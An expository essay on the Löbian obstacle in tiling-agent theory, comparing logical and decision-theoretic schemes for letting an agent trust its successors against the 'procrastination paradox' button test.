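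Each agent works through a list of claims of the form "this action is worth at least u", from the highest u down, and takes the action in the first claim it can prove in PA. Suppose the next agent's list starts with the claim that exploding is worth more than −10. The claim is false, so the next agent won't explode. But PA would prove the claim if PA were inconsistent, and the present agent can't prove that PA is consistent. So the present agent can't rule out an explosion, and it quits.

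Suppose every list starts with the claim that continuing is worth slightly less than the maximum for that step. Let E be the statement "every agent continues".

1. Suppose PA proves E. Then PA can add up the earnings and prove the first claim on every list.
2. Every agent therefore continues, which is what E says.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves E, then E". By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

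So every agent in the endless line continues, and all of them use the same sound theory. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because each agent knows exactly what its successor will do and doesn't need to trust the successor's judgement. The result is also fragile, since it fails if a single claim about exploding comes before the right claim about continuing.

The trick can't help with the button. Löb's theorem supplies beliefs that would become true if agents held them, but if the agents all believe that somebody will press the button later, they all wait and nobody presses it.

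Critch (2016) uses the same kind of belief to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch shows that this works even when the programs can examine only a limited number of proofs. The scheme doesn't depend on how the other program is written, whereas in earlier schemes programs checked whether they were identical.

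### Trusting only short proofs

Real successors also have limited searches, which seems to offer a way out. For any statement φ, PA proves "if φ has a proof in PA of at most a million symbols, then φ". There are only finitely many candidate proofs. If one of them proves φ, then φ is a theorem of PA. If none does, PA can refute the condition by checking each one. So a parent can vouch for the decisions at hand, one at a time, without the full soundness schema.

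Checking every candidate proof takes vastly longer than reading any one of them, so the parent needs a much higher limit on proof length than its successor, and the parent's maker needs a higher limit still. As with the ladder described earlier, if every agent vouches for the next in this way, these limits shrink until they are useless, and the last agent presses the button.

Critch's version of Löb's theorem rules out the shortcut of proving once, in general, that proofs within the limit are reliable. Roughly, suppose a theory proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof within some limit, where the limit grows fast enough with k. Then the theory already proves p(k) for every large enough k.

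### Other logics and other agents

Another idea is to accept the contradiction. LessWrong's list of posts on tiling agents includes a very early draft about agents that use a paraconsistent logic, which drops the rule that a contradiction proves everything. Dropping that rule alone would not help, because neither the button argument nor the proof of Löb's theorem uses it. The logic would also have to weaken the ordinary rules for "if".

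Recent work has moved away from proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility. An agent at one decision point trusts another decision point if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify what it does there. The paper's simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If only outward behaviour affects utility, any policy with self-modification is worth the same as one that behaves identically without it, so self-modification is never strictly better.

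Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because a single computation makes all the decisions and nothing has to trust anything else. They also prove a theorem for an agent that chooses one response at a time. The agent must estimate the value of its best later choice as well as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also assume that one rewrite can't force another. They hope to relax this assumption, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, since no agent observes the result of an infinite chain of rewrites at any finite time.

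They don't discuss the button, but an agent that chooses its whole policy at once should press at some step, provided it knows that never pressing is worth 0. An agent that chooses one response at a time may wait at every step if it is sure that it will press at some other step, because pressing and waiting are then tied. One of their theorems assumes that there are no coordination failures, but this assumption allows the tie because it requires only that a better policy's actions look at least as good as the agent's own.

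Amin keeps proofs but removes the need to trust future ones. A proposer, such as a language model, submits each change with a finished proof to the small checker mentioned earlier. In Amin's main example, the system is a programming language, and a change must not alter the results of existing programs. The checker accepts a change that gives a meaning to applying the number 2 to 3 and 4, with 24 as the result, but rejects one that would double every numerical result.

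The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise at this checker, because nobody has to approve a proof that doesn't exist yet. The system can also alter the checker's policy, but only through another checker one level up, and Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection as an open question. Leaving old results unchanged is a safety goal, so the button test doesn't apply to the design as it stands. If the system had a job with no deadline, "leave it to the next version" would pass the checker every time, because it changes no existing result.

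### The schemes compared

In the table, "nobody" means that the agents can all wait forever if a suggester keeps proposing it.

| Scheme | Sound? | Trust in the successor | Length of the line | Who presses the button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC with no trust axioms | yes, if ZFC is | none in general | no handovers by the general argument | agent 0 |
| Same-theory trust | inconsistent | full | endless | nobody |
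| Endless series without a guard | inconsistent | full | endless | nobody |
| Iterated provability with a limited depth | yes, if the theory is | one level fewer each time | fixed in advance | the last agent at the latest |
| Weaver's layers of assertibility | only nonstandard models | one layer fewer each time | endless | nobody |
| Self-referential criterion ψ | yes, but every action meets the criterion | empty | endless | nobody |
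| Guarded descending sequence | consistent but unsound | full | endless | nobody |
| Consistency-only sequence | yes | Π1 statements | endless | agent 0 |
| Series built with θ | yes | Σ1 statements | endless, but some agents run out of time | some agent |
| Finite ladder | yes | full | fixed in advance | the last agent at the latest |
| Ladder of ordinals | yes | full | finite, but not fixed in advance | the last agent at the latest |
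| Parametric polymorphism | yes, for every κ | full, with κ lowered by one | endless | agent 0 |
| Kosoy's variant | false belief about κ | full | endless | nobody |
| Christiano's probabilistic logic | wrong about the ordinary numbers | nearly full for single sentences | endless | nobody |
| Reflective oracles | right about programs, wrong about the button | full | endless | possibly nobody |
| Logical induction | errors shrink over time | approximate | endless | unknown |
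| Demski and colleagues, one response at a time | depends on the agent's beliefs | partly assumed | endless | possibly nobody |
| Amin's checker | yes, if the checker is | none needed for finished proofs | endless | not applicable |

Discounting doesn't have its own row because it changes the goal and leaves the trust alone.

### Whether every proposal should face the button

The best argument for the test is that it takes little effort and finds mistakes. Soares needed only a button, a copy and a fallback to expose the weakness in Kosoy's variant. While preparing her answer, Kosoy also found that one of her conditions was missing a piece she had wrongly thought redundant.

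Sceptics doubt that the Löbian obstacle matters for real machines. People predict their own behaviour well enough without proofs, and programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method works for all programs. A machine could restrict itself to successors that are easy to analyse. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw a diagram of every move between groups that the successor might make. It could then prove that the successor has some property by checking that the property holds for every path through the diagram.

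This method works for the button. If every path leads to a press, no path can return to the same group before the press, because it could then repeat that loop forever. The press must therefore come within as many steps as there are groups. This gives an open-ended goal a deadline, so even agents that trust only consistency can delegate it. However, the diagram is useful only if the successor is simple enough, which probably rules out one much cleverer than its parent.

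Defenders of the research answer that the Löbian obstacle arises when an agent tries to approve a successor by the same argument that its designers used to approve the agent, and that it has little to do with the general difficulty of analysing programs. They add that a machine might make billions of small changes to itself, and that informal reasoning can't supply enough confidence in each one. If one change in a million were harmful, a billion changes would include about a thousand harmful ones.

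That is a good reason to care about the obstacle, but it is less relevant to the button. The changes at issue do damage at some definite time, and even an agent that uses the guarded sequence never wrongly proves that a checkable harm won't happen. Failing the button test should therefore disqualify a scheme only for goals without a deadline.

Avoiding the procrastination paradox isn't enough either, since an agent using plain ZFC avoids it by refusing to approve any successor. A more useful test would check both whether the agent approves a harmless copy of itself and whether any agent presses the button. Plain ZFC fails the first check, and same-theory trust fails the second. Parametric polymorphism passes both, provided that the copy's job is to avoid harm.
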